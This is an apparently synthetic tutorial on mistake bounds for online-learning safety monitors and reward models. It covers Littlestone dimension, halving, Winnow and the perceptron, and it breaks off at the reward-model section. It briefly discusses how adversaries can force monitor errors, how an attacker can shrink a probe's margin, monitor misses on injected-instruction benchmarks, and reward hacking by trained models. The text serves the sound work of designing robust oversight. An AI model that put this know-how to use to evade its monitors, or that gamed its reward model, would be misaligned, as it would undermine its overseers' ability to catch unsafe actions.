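# Mistake bounds for monitors and reward models that learn a safety rule online

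## What does it mean to learn a safety rule online, and what counts as a mistake?

In machine learning theory, an online learning algorithm receives items one at a time, makes a prediction about each, sees the right answer and updates itself before the next item. Each wrong prediction counts as a mistake. The classic results in this field are mistake bounds, which limit the total number of mistakes no matter how long the run lasts.

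Monitors and reward models can both learn a safety rule online. A monitor is a classifier that passes or flags each of an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. A reward model scores outputs; developers train it on human or AI judgements, then use its scores to train another model. Each approximates a rule that nobody has written down in full, such as which actions are unsafe or which of two answers is better. Here, "learner" means either one, treated as an algorithm that predicts, receives a verdict and updates.

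A monitor or reward model may need to keep learning after release because its developers cannot list in advance everything it will meet. As OpenAI put it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on the privacy norms and policies of one organisation, so a definition of harm fixed before release will be too loose in some places and too strict in others. The paper proposes a monitor that improves from the errors its own users report.

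The mistake-bound model is much older than these systems. Littlestone (1988) set it out in the form still in use in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, and noted that in 1972 Barzdin and Freivald had discussed essentially the same way of counting mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) draws on this theory for learned verifiers, which are models that check another model's written reasoning.

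### One round

Learning proceeds in rounds, and every round has the same four steps:

1. An item arrives.
2. The learner predicts one of two answers.
3. The label, the correct verdict on that item, comes in.
4. The learner updates, and the next round begins.

The learner has to commit itself before it sees the label. If the two differ, that round counts as one mistake.

For a monitor, the item might be an agent's request to send a message. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one coworker shares a client's insurance information with another who has no clear need to know it. If the monitor passes the message and a reviewer then labels it unsafe, the mistake is a missed violation. If the monitor flags a routine message that the reviewer labels safe, the mistake is a false alarm. In either case, the monitor receives the label and may treat the next such message differently.

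For a reward model, the item is a prompt together with two outputs, and the label says which output is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected labels of this kind by showing people two responses at each step of a conversation. People working on helpfulness picked the better response, and people trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. The reward model never sees a correct score, only the outcome of comparisons. The usual link between the two, given for instance in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), is

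$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Scores of 2.1 and 1.3 differ by 0.8, which gives the first output a 69% chance of being the preferred one. The learner's prediction is simply the output with the higher score. If the judge picks the other, the learner has made one mistake, and it would still be one mistake had the formula given 51% or 99%. Counting mistakes therefore discards some information that matters in training, where the size of a score has an effect as well as the order.

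### Five items and three candidate rules

Suppose every item has a whole-number severity score from 1 to 1,023, and the true safety rule is that items scoring at or above some cut-off are unsafe and the rest are safe. The learner knows the rule has this form but does not know the cut-off. There are 1,024 possible rules, including one whose cut-off is so high that it flags nothing. This set of candidate rules is called the learner's hypothesis class.

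In a small example, suppose the class contains only three cut-offs, listed in the order 300, 700, 500. The learner always predicts with the first rule on the list that no label has yet contradicted. Five items then arrive.

| Round | Severity score | Rule in use | Prediction | Label | Result | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 300 | flag | unsafe | correct | 300, 700, 500 |
| 2 | 420 | 300 | flag | safe | false alarm | 700, 500 |
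| 3 | 120 | 700 | pass | safe | correct | 700, 500 |
| 4 | 610 | 700 | pass | unsafe | missed violation | 500 |
| 5 | 540 | 500 | flag | unsafe | correct | 500 |

The last column shows the version space, the set of rules in the class that agree with every label so far. It never grows, and it stays the same in rounds 1 and 3 because all the surviving rules gave the same answer on those items.

The cut-off at 500 agrees with all five labels. A rule in the class that agrees with every label is called a consistent target, and the case where one is assumed to exist is called the realizable case. In this case, each mistake rules out at least the rule the learner was using, and no label can rule out the true rule. With three candidates, the learner therefore makes at most two mistakes, however many items it sees. In general, Sutherland and Hu (2025) prove in *Online Learning* that a learner that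 always uses a rule that agrees with all labels so far makes at most $N-1$ mistakes with a class of $N$ rules.

That number is a mistake bound. Littlestone defines a mistake bound for a learning algorithm on a class as any number at least as large as the most mistakes the algorithm can make, over every target in the class and every sequence of items. For the class of all 1,024 cut-offs, the argument above gives a bound of 1,023. A better way of choosing predictions lowers the bound to 10, which is the Littlestone dimension of this class and the best that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

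A small mistake bound is possible here only because the true rule must be a cut-off. Suppose instead that any assignment of "safe" and "unsafe" to the 1,023 scores could be the true rule. An opponent could then present each score once, wait for the prediction and declare the opposite label. Because no score comes up twice, the labels never contradict one another, and some allowed rule fits them all. The learner is wrong all 1,023 times, so the only limit on its mistakes is the number of scores. Topics in Learning Theory's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorem* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that this strategy works against every deterministic learner.

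If the fifth item in the table, which scores 540, were labelled safe instead, the learner would flag it and make a third mistake, which the argument above ruled out. That argument is valid, but it holds only if one of the three rules agrees with every label. Now none of them agrees with all five, so the version space is empty. A cut-off at 600 would fit all five labels, but it is not in the class. If an item scoring 640 were then labelled safe, after one scoring 610 had been labelled unsafe, no cut-off would fit.

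For cases like these, theorists compare the learner with the best rule available. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, define regret over $T$ rounds as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t] \;-\; \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[h(x_t) \neq y_t],$$

where $x_t$ is the item in round $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction, $y_t$ the label, and $H$ the hypothesis class. The first sum counts the learner's mistakes and the second those of the best single rule, chosen with hindsight. With the altered label the learner has three mistakes. The cut-offs at 500 and 700 would each have made one, and the cut-off at 300 two, so the regret is $3 - 1 = 2$. With the original labels the best rule made none, and regret and mistakes were the same number. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so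 that the learner's excess errors per item shrink towards zero. Low regret can still go with many errors: if the best rule in the class is wrong a thousand times, a learner with a regret of 2 is wrong 1,002 times.

### Mistake bounds and test accuracy

Developers usually describe a monitor by its accuracy on a test set, which is the share of unseen labelled items that the frozen model gets right. That accuracy carries over to future items if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Kakade's lecture notes, *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, give this condition as the premise of statistical learning and describe online learning as assuming nothing about how the data arise.

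The condition can fail badly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports on Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content-safety classifier from Meta, used as a monitor on two sets of violations. It flagged 85% of a curated set but only 54% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data a tool-using agent reads. Someone who knew only the first figure would have expected about 15 misses per hundred attacks on AgentDojo, when there were 46. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. The paper's explanation is that a catalogue of harmful content covers only part of what counts as a violation when an agent acts.

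With reward models, the training process itself causes drift. The model being trained learns to produce outputs that score well, and these become less like the outputs the reward model learned from. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that scores can then become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Meta faced this problem with its Llama 2 chat models, whose outputs shifted as the models improved. *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting new human preferences in weekly batches, which helped keep the reward model accurate on the latest version's outputs.

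A mistake bound holds even if future items don't resemble past ones. Littlestone allows an adversary to choose the items and their order, which covers both an attacker probing a monitor and a model in training that drifts towards whatever its reward model overrates. The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. A bound of 10 guarantees that at least 99.999% of a million predictions are correct, but it also permits ten errors in the first twenty items, or a perfect record until the last ten. Littlestone gives the example of a sequence that repeats one familiar item any number of times before moving to items the learner cannot yet handle. A long run without mistakes is therefore no evidence that the learner will make no more.

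The bound also no longer holds if the corrections stop. If the developers freeze the monitor in the table after round 3, when it has made one mistake and is using the cut-off at 700, it will pass every item scored from 500 to 699, however many arrive. All of these items are unsafe. A frozen model may have good test accuracy, but it has no mistake bound below the number of items it will see, unless it already happens to be right. Littlestone notes, however, that an algorithm with a mistake bound can be turned into one that does well under the statistical assumption, where learning ends before errors are counted.

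Updating a rule does not by itself guarantee anything. *EvoRS* (2026) revises a reward system during training as new failures appear. On writing tasks, signs of reward hacking, meaning outputs that exploit flaws in the scoring, increased under both a fixed reward system and one whose scoring criteria change during training, but stayed lower under EvoRS. This improvement was measured on particular tasks, whereas a mistake bound is a theorem that holds only where its premises do.

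### What the basic model assumes

The basic model has six premises. Real monitors and reward models break most of them, and the sections that follow relax them.

- One fixed rule produces every label, from the first item to the last. Kim and colleagues list shifting user expectations among the reasons why monitors go out of date.
- That rule is in the learner's hypothesis class. A class made up of cut-offs on a severity score has no room for a rule that also depends on who will receive the data.
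- Every label is correct. User reports can be mistaken, and safety datasets often follow different policies and so label similar material in conflicting ways, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) observes.
- A label arrives in every round. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, feedback came only for items that the monitor had got wrong, and sparsely. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session, after which the user examines it and may decide that the alarm was false; a session that the monitor never pauses gets no such check.
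- The learner updates before the next item. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models about once a week, and Kim and colleagues refresh their monitor's memory periodically. Between updates the same mistake can recur as often as the same kind of item does, and each recurrence adds to the total.
- All mistakes count alike. A missed violation that leaks a client's records adds one to the count, and so does a false alarm that holds up a harmless email.

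## How many mistakes can a learner of a fixed rule be forced to make?

Suppose for now that all six premises hold. When a learner predicts with any one rule that fits the labels so far, a mistake may remove only that rule. In the halving algorithm, the learner instead counts how many rules in the version space would flag each new item and how many would pass it, then predicts the more common answer, breaking ties either way. If the label contradicts the prediction, at least half of the surviving rules were wrong, and the learner removes them.

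Sutherland and Hu derive the bound in two steps. After $M$ mistakes, at most $|H|/2^M$ of the original $|H|$ rules survive. The true rule always survives, so

$$1 \le \frac{|H|}{2^M}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le \log_2 |H|.$$

For the 1,024 cut-offs this gives 10 mistakes instead of 1,023, and for a class of a million rules it gives 19. Correct predictions can also remove rules, which only helps. With the three cut-offs from the earlier table (300, 700 and 500), a halving learner avoids the false alarm on the item that scores 420, because two of the three rules pass it. It makes at most one mistake on any sequence, while the learner in the table made two.

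The logarithm of the class size is an upper bound for finite classes, but it is far too high for some of them, and it gives no bound for infinite classes. Littlestone found the exact number of mistakes that can be forced by working out what an adversary needs to keep making a learner err.

### Mistake trees

A mistake tree is the adversary's plan for every prediction the learner might make. It is a binary tree with an item at each internal node and two branches below it, one labelled "safe" and the other "unsafe". Each path from the root to a leaf gives a sequence of labelled items. The tree is complete if all these paths have the same length, which is the tree's depth.

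A class shatters a tree if, for every path, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels along it. Different paths may need different rules. For example, a severity score with three levels has four possible cut-offs, counting the rule that flags nothing. These four rules shatter the tree of depth 2 that has the score 2 at the root, the score 1 on the "unsafe" side and the score 3 on the "safe" side. The path "2 unsafe, 1 unsafe" fits a cut-off at 1, "2 unsafe, 1 safe" fits a cut-off at 2, "2 safe, 3 unsafe" fits a cut-off at 3, and "2 safe, 3 safe" fits the rule that flags nothing.

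The Littlestone dimension of a class $H$, written $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$, is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. If the class shatters trees of every depth, the dimension is infinite. A class with a single rule has dimension 0, since that rule can follow only one branch at any node.

The dimension never exceeds $\log_2|H|$. A complete tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ paths, and no rule can fit two of them, because any two paths split at some node and give the item there opposite labels. A shattered tree of depth $d$ therefore requires at least $2^d$ rules.

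### Why the dimension is the exact answer

**No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ mistakes.** The class $H$ shatters a complete tree of depth $d = \mathrm{Ldim}(H)$. An adversary presents the item at the root, waits for the learner's prediction and declares the opposite label. It then follows the branch for that label and repeats the process with the next item, so the learner is wrong in each of the $d$ rounds. Because $H$ shatters the tree, some rule in $H$ agrees with every label the adversary has given, so the labels are still consistent with a fixed rule, as the setting requires.

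Against a deterministic learner, it makes no difference whether the adversary chooses the true rule at the start or at the end. An adversary who knows the algorithm can run it in advance, see what it will predict at every step, and write down the whole sequence and the rule behind it before the first round.

**Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ mistakes.** When item $x$ arrives, the algorithm splits the current version space $V$ into $V_{\text{safe}}$, the rules that pass $x$, and $V_{\text{unsafe}}$, the rules that flag it. It predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving predicts the label whose group has more rules. If one group is empty, it predicts the other label.

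Every mistake lowers the dimension. Suppose $V$ has dimension $d$. If both groups also had dimension $d$, each would shatter a complete tree of depth $d$. Putting $x$ at a new root, with one of these trees under each branch, would then give a tree of depth $d+1$ that $V$ shatters, which is a contradiction. So at least one group has dimension at most $d-1$. When the learner errs, the rules that survive are those in the group it did not choose. That group's dimension is no larger than the other's, so it is at most $d-1$.

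The dimension starts at $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$ and falls by at least one with every mistake. Once it reaches 0, the remaining rules agree on every item, since an item on which they differed would make a tree of depth 1, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Together, the two arguments show that the optimal mistake bound is exactly the Littlestone dimension. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, point out that an exact match is unusual, because most dimensions in learning theory give the difficulty of learning only up to constant factors.

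The same reasoning yields a formula that is often the easiest way to compute the dimension. If the rules in $H$ disagree on at least one item, then

$$\mathrm{Ldim}(H) = 1 + \max_x \min\big(\mathrm{Ldim}(H_{x,\text{safe}}),\ \mathrm{Ldim}(H_{x,\text{unsafe}})\big),$$

where $x$ ranges over the items on which they disagree, and $H_{x,\text{safe}}$ and $H_{x,\text{unsafe}}$ are the rules that pass and flag it.

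Halving can make more mistakes than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Consider nine candidate rules. Five flag item A, and each of these also flags a different one of five further items. The other four pass item A and between them label items B and C in all four possible ways. Every rule labels everything else safe. When item A arrives, halving follows the majority and flags it. If the label is "safe", four rules remain, and the adversary can force one more mistake on B and another on C, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm passes item A, because the four rules have dimension 2 and the five have dimension 1. If the label is "safe", it has made no mistakes and can make at most two, and if the label is "unsafe", it has made one and can make only one more.

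### Ten forced mistakes on a severity score

For cut-offs the two algorithms have the same bound. Number the 1,024 rules by their cut-off, so that rule $a$ flags every score of $a$ or more and rule 1,024 flags nothing. The labels seen so far always leave an unbroken run of cut-offs, and any new item splits that run into a lower and an upper part. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, use this to reduce the formula above to a recursion on the number $s$ of cut-offs left:

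$$L(1) = 0, \qquad L(s) = 1 + \max_{1 \le s_1 < s} \min\big(L(s_1),\, L(s-s_1)\big).$$

The adversary does best by splitting the run as evenly as possible, which gives $L(s) = \lfloor \log_2 s \rfloor$. With 1,024 cut-offs, it can force 10 mistakes.

The root of the tree is an item that scores 512. Cut-offs from 1 to 512 make it unsafe, and cut-offs from 513 to 1,024 make it safe, so 512 rules remain either way. The "unsafe" branch leads to an item that scores 256, and the "safe" branch leads to one that scores 768. The third level has the scores 128, 384, 640 and 896. The tenth and last level has the 512 odd scores, and each of the 1,024 leaves below it corresponds to one cut-off. Every score from 1 to 1,023 appears in the tree once.

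Here are four rounds against a learner that happens to pass, flag, flag and pass:

| Round | Possible cut-offs | Severity score | Prediction | Label | Result | Cut-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 512 | pass | unsafe | missed violation | 512 |
| 2 | 1 to 512 | 256 | flag | safe | false alarm | 256 |
| 3 | 257 to 512 | 384 | flag | safe | false alarm | 128 |
| 4 | 385 to 512 | 448 | pass | unsafe | missed violation | 64 |

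The cut-off now lies between 385 and 448. The adversary continues with an item that scores 416 and can force six more mistakes.

Every item in this game produces a tie, so how a halving learner breaks ties determines which kind of mistake it makes, though the mistake bound is 10 either way. If it flags on ties, it raises ten false alarms in a row, on scores 512, 768, 896 and so on up to 1,023, and the true rule turns out to flag nothing. If it passes on ties, it misses ten violations in a row, on scores 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, and the true rule turns out to flag everything.

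Doubling the number of severity levels adds only one mistake, but adding separate cut-offs can add more. Daga and Ramu prove that when two classes apply to separate sets of items, and any rule from one can go with any rule from the other, their dimensions add up. Suppose a monitor sorts items into twelve categories of harm and has an unknown cut-off on a 1,023-level score in each. An adversary can then force 120 mistakes, ten in each category, because the learner can't use what it learns about privacy violations to find the cut-off for violent content.

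### Classes whose size misleads

Suppose an intruder controls exactly one of 1,023 accounts, and the safety rule is that everything from that account is unsafe and everything else is safe. There are 1,023 candidate rules, so the logarithmic bound is nine mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is only 1, because if the first item in a mistake tree comes from account 17 and is labeled "unsafe", only one rule survives and the tree can go no deeper on that side. A learner that passes everything until its first mistake then knows which account the intruder controls, so it makes only one mistake, even with a billion accounts.

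Halving also makes at most one mistake here, far fewer than its general bound allows, because nearly all the rules agree that any given account is safe.

If the score can instead be any number between 0 and 1, with an unknown cut-off, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. Sutherland and Hu describe one that keeps track of the highest score labelled safe and the lowest labelled unsafe, presents the number halfway between them, and contradicts the learner's prediction. Some cut-off in the remaining gap always fits the labels, so the adversary can continue forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

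The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way, and it governs learning from randomly drawn items. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, the lowest value possible for a class with at least two rules. A cut-off can make any one item safe or unsafe, but no cut-off makes an item with score 0.3 unsafe and an item with score 0.7 safe. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, because a class that can label $k$ items in every possible way shatters a tree of depth $k$ that uses one of those items at every node of each level. The Littlestone dimension can be larger because the next item in a general mistake tree may depend on the labels so far, which lets the adversary keep narrowing the range of possible cut-offs.

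The Littlestone dimension of cut-offs on a single score is infinite only because the adversary can choose scores with unlimited precision. Scores stored in 32 bits take at most about 4.3 billion values, so their cut-offs have dimension at most 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, each further decimal place adds three or four mistakes to the bound. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that researchers usually read Littlestone's theorem as a negative result, since the dimension is infinite even for a class this simple, but that reading is too pessimistic for a single score stored in a computer.

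### Safe operating ranges

Many quantities are unsafe at both ends. An agent that sends almost no requests per minute may have stalled, and one that sends thousands may be overloading a server. The rule is then an interval with two unknown limits, and readings inside it are safe. Until recently, theorists knew the Littlestone dimension of such classes only up to constant factors. For an interval on $m \ge 3$ levels, Daga and Ramu prove that it is exactly

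$$\max\left( 2\left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{4(m+1)}{7} \right\rfloor,\ \ 2\left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{2(m+1)}{5} \right\rfloor + 1 \right).$$

For 1,023 levels the two expressions are 18 and 17, so the answer is 18. They also give exact values for rules with several separate safe ranges. The table below applies their formulas to 1,023 levels and compares the results with the VC dimension and the halving bound.

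| Rule on 1,023 severity levels | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Halving bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one level is unsafe | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| One cut-off | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One safe range | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Up to two safe ranges | 4 | 33 | 35 |
| Up to three safe ranges | 6 | 46 | 50 |
| Any set of levels may be unsafe | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

At this size, doubling the number of levels adds one mistake for every limit the learner has to find, or two for a single range and four for two ranges. It adds no more than that because the learner can group the new levels into neighbouring pairs and treat each pair as one level of the old, coarser scale. The learner runs its old algorithm on whichever member of a pair arrives first, then repeats that member's label when the other arrives. The repeated label is wrong only if a limit falls between the two members, and each limit can fall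 inside only one pair.

The obvious way to learn a safe range is to flag everything until a reviewer labels a reading safe, then search separately for the lower and upper limits. If the first safe reading is 512, each limit has 512 candidates, and each search can lead to nine mistakes. Including the false alarm that revealed the first safe reading, the total can reach 19, one more than necessary. Daga and Ramu found the same gap of one mistake at 50,847 of the 99,999 sizes below 100,000, and no larger gap at any of them.

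To avoid that one mistake, the learner must sometimes pass a reading before anyone has confirmed that any reading is safe. Few developers would want a monitor to do that just to make 18 mistakes instead of 19. The cautious learner also averaged fewer mistakes in 1,000 simulated trials on 1,023 levels, with random ranges and randomly ordered readings. It made 6.8 on average, and the worst-case optimal learner made 9.0. The Littlestone dimension is the best mistake bound any learner can guarantee, but the algorithm that achieves it need not be the best one to run.

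Daga and Ramu checked their interval formulas in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check covers the dimension but not Littlestone's theorem, which turns the dimension into a number of mistakes, or their results on learners that make random choices.

### What a learner gains by using chance

The adversary in the lower bound relies on knowing what the learner will predict. Filmus and colleagues study learners that instead flag an item with some probability $p$. The adversary knows $p$ but not the outcome of the draw. The expected number of mistakes in that round is $p$ if the label is "safe" and $1-p$ if it is "unsafe".

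An adversary can still do damage by picking each label with a fair coin. Whatever $p$ is, the learner then makes half a mistake per round on average, because $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$. If the adversary walks down a shattered tree in this way, the expected total is half the average length of the walk. The tree need not be complete, so some paths may be longer than others. Filmus and colleagues define the randomised Littlestone dimension as the largest total that an adversary can reach like this,

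$$\mathrm{RL}(H) = \tfrac12 \sup_{T} E_T,$$

where $T$ ranges over the trees that $H$ shatters and $E_T$ is the average length of a random walk from the root of $T$ to a leaf. They prove that this is exactly the best expected number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee.

For the 1,024 cut-offs it is 5, half of the deterministic bound. In the ten-item game above, the learner flags each item with probability one half, so it makes five mistakes on average but has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten wrong.

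When an item splits the rules unevenly, the best learner shifts its odds. It chooses $p$ so that the worse of two totals is as small as possible:

$$\max\big(\,p + \mathrm{RL}(V_{\text{safe}}),\ \ 1-p + \mathrm{RL}(V_{\text{unsafe}})\,\big).$$

Suppose four cut-offs remain, and three of them pass the next item while one flags it. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner flags the item. If the correct answer is to pass it, three cut-offs remain, with a randomised dimension of 0.75, so the learner's expected mistakes from this item onward are at most $p + 0.75$. If the correct answer is to flag it, one cut-off remains, with a randomised dimension of 0, so the bound is $1 - p$. The two bounds are equal when $p = 1/8$. With that choice, the learner expects at most 0.875 mistakes in either case, which is within the bound of 1 that applied before the item arrived.

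Randomising lowers the mistake bound by at most a factor of two for any class, because the adversary can always use a complete tree of depth $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$. For some classes it barely helps. When exactly one of $N$ accounts is unsafe, the randomised dimension is $1 - 2^{-(N-1)}$, which is $7/8$ for four accounts and almost exactly 1 for 1,023. For a safe range on 1,023 levels, Daga and Ramu's bounds place the randomised dimension between 9.37 and 10, compared with 18 for a deterministic learner.

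The gain depends on keeping the monitor's random draws secret. An attacker who can predict them faces a deterministic learner and can again force ten mistakes on the severity score.

### Testers who search for failures

Instead of waiting for a monitor to make mistakes in use, developers can have testers search for an item it gets wrong, then repair the monitor and have the new version tested. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analysed an abstract form of this process, called learning from equivalence queries. The learner proposes a complete rule and, if the rule is wrong, receives a counterexample, which is an item that the rule gets wrong, together with the correct label. The process stops when the learner proposes the right rule.

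The smallest number of counterexamples that a learner can guarantee is again the Littlestone dimension, because a learner for either setting can do the job of the other:

- Start with an online learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes. At each stage, let it propose the rule made up of its current predictions for every possible item. A counterexample is an item on which that prediction is wrong, so it counts as one of the learner's mistakes. There can be at most $M$ of them.
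- Start with a learner that needs at most $M$ counterexamples. Online, predict with the rule it currently proposes. Whenever a prediction is wrong, give it that item as a counterexample and ask for its next proposal. The predictions can be wrong at most $M$ times.

For the severity score, ten repairs are therefore enough whichever failures the testers find, but this bound depends on how the developers make the repairs. Suppose they start with a cut-off at 1, which flags everything, and respond to each reported false alarm by raising the cut-off just enough to pass that item. Testers who report the score 1, then 2, then 3, and so on can force 1,023 repairs. Each repair corrects every known failure but makes little progress because it changes as little as possible. To stay within ten, the developers have to move the cut-off to the middle of the range still in doubt, which changes the monitor's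 verdict on many items that nobody has reported.

The developers may also need to release a monitor that they know cannot be exactly right. In the intruder example, every candidate rule flags one account, but the learner that makes one mistake begins by passing everything. If company policy required each version to flag exactly one account, testers could report that account as a false alarm every time, and it might take 1,022 repairs to reach the intruder. The halving algorithm, as the Encyclopedia of Algorithms (2014) describes, also proposes the majority verdict of all surviving rules, which may not match any single rule. The entry gives a method for learning Boolean circuits of a certain size that may propose circuits larger than the one being learned.

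In Angluin's model, the absence of a counterexample means that the rule is correct, but real testers may fail to find a counterexample that exists. Ten repairs suffice only if the testers find a failure whenever there is one, and searching some of the possible inputs establishes nothing about the rest. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies testers who search only within a certain distance of known examples, while an attacker may alter an example by up to a certain distance. If the testers' distance is smaller than the attacker's, then for a wide variety of classes no algorithm can guarantee robust learning for every distribution of the data. If the two distances are equal, robust learning becomes possible, and Gourdeau uses mistake bounds from online learning to bound the number of searches needed.

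## How large is the bound for monitors and reward models of familiar kinds, and can it be computed?

The severity score has a mistake bound of 10 because all its candidate rules share one simple form. Most monitors and reward models weigh many features of an item. The number of mistakes an adversary can force on them depends on what their developers can assume about the rule that combines those features.

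### Monitors that look for warning signs

Suppose a monitor checks every action an agent takes for 1,024 features, such as whether the action deletes a file, reads a password or sends data outside the company. An action is unsafe if it has at least one of five particular features, but the learner isn't told which five. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five features from 1,024. The halving algorithm would therefore make at most 43 mistakes, but it would have to evaluate 9.3 trillion rules for each action.

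Littlestone introduced a much cheaper algorithm, Winnow, which stores only one weight per feature. Every weight starts at 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the features that an action has, and flags the action if the total exceeds half the number of features, which is 512 here. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

- After a missed violation, it doubles the weight of every feature the action has.
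- After a false alarm, it sets the weight of every feature the action has to 0.

If $k$ of the $n$ features are relevant, Winnow makes at most $2k\log_2 n + 2$ mistakes. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 5$, the bound is 102. The proof bounds the number of missed violations first and then the number of false alarms.

An unsafe action has at least one relevant feature, so each missed violation doubles at least one of the five relevant weights. False alarms never change these weights, because a safe action has no relevant features. A weight starts at 1 and can double only when the action's total is 512 or less, so it never exceeds 1,024. Each of the five relevant weights can therefore double at most ten times, which limits missed violations to 50.

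The weights initially sum to 1,024. Each missed violation adds at most 512 to the sum, and each false alarm removes at least 512. Because the sum can't fall below zero, there are at most two more false alarms than missed violations, so at most 52 false alarms.

An adversary can force all 50 missed violations by presenting an action whose only feature is relevant ten times in a row, then doing the same with each of the other four relevant features. Winnow passes the identical action ten times, even though a label marks it as unsafe each time. A halving learner never repeats a mistake on an identical action. Developers who use Winnow can get the same protection by storing past labels and looking up each action before they consult the weights. A single wrong label is harder to repair, because if a reviewer marks an unsafe action as safe after Winnow has flagged it, the weights of the relevant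 features in that action drop to 0, and doubling cannot raise them again.

Littlestone also proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $k\lfloor\log_2(n/k)\rfloor$ mistakes on this class, and this lower bound is 35 here. The Littlestone dimension therefore lies between 35 and 43, and Winnow's bound is less than three times the best possible.

The bound grows with the logarithm of $n$, so extra features raise it only slightly. Doubling the number of features adds ten mistakes to the bound. Developers can also add a feature for every pair, such as "reads a password and sends data outside the company". That gives 524,800 features in all, and if five single features or pairs make an action unsafe, the bound is 192 mistakes.

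### Linear probes on a model's activations

A linear probe is a monitor that reads a model's activations, the long list of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. It flags an item if a weighted sum of these numbers is positive. Write $x$ for the activations, $w$ for the weights, and $y$ for the label, which is $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe. The perceptron, an algorithm that Rosenblatt published in 1958, starts with $w = 0$ and updates only after a mistake:

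$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x.$$

It adds the activations of a violation it missed and subtracts those of an item it wrongly flagged.

Even an unknown cut-off on a real-valued score has an infinite Littlestone dimension, so a finite mistake bound for the perceptron needs a further assumption. Some weight vector $u$ of length 1 must put every item on the correct side by at least a fixed margin $\gamma > 0$, so that $y\,(u\cdot x) \ge \gamma$. If no $x$ is longer than $R$, the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, a result that *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits to Novikoff in 1962. The proof, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also outlines, bounds the length of the perceptron's weight vector $w$ from below and above after $M$ mistakes.

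Each mistake increases $u\cdot w$ by $y\,(u\cdot x)$, which is at least $\gamma$, so $u\cdot w \ge M\gamma$ after $M$ mistakes. Since $u$ has length 1, $w$ has length at least $M\gamma$.

The length of $w$ also can't grow quickly. When the perceptron errs, $y\,(w\cdot x) \le 0$, so

$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y\,(w\cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \le \|w\|^2 + R^2.$$

After $M$ mistakes, $\|w\| \le R\sqrt{M}$. Putting the two together gives

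$$M\gamma \le \|w\| \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

With $R = 1$ and a margin of 0.05, the bound is 400 mistakes, however many activations the probe reads. If it reads at least 400, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes. An adversary can present 400 items, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, and give each item the opposite label to the one the learner predicts. The weight vector with $+\tfrac{1}{20}$ or $-\tfrac{1}{20}$ in each of those positions, matching the sign of the label, has length 1 and fits every label with a margin of exactly 0.05.

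The margin matters even when the rule depends on a single score. If no item scores within 0.05 of an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, an adversary can force at most three mistakes, because it runs out of room to present new items between the old ones. Without a margin, it can force infinitely many.

A developer can't know the margin in advance, because it depends on every item the probe will ever see, and a single borderline item can shrink it. An attacker can shrink it deliberately by searching for inputs that the true rule only just classifies as unsafe. Halving the margin quadruples the bound.

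The perceptron is also a poor choice when only a few features matter. On the warning-sign rule with five relevant features out of 1,024, an adversary can force any algorithm that only adds and subtracts items, as the perceptron does, to make at least 514 mistakes. Winnow makes at most 102 mistakes on the same rule.

### Reward models and comparisons

A linear reward model gives output $y$ for prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features. The difference between two scores is then

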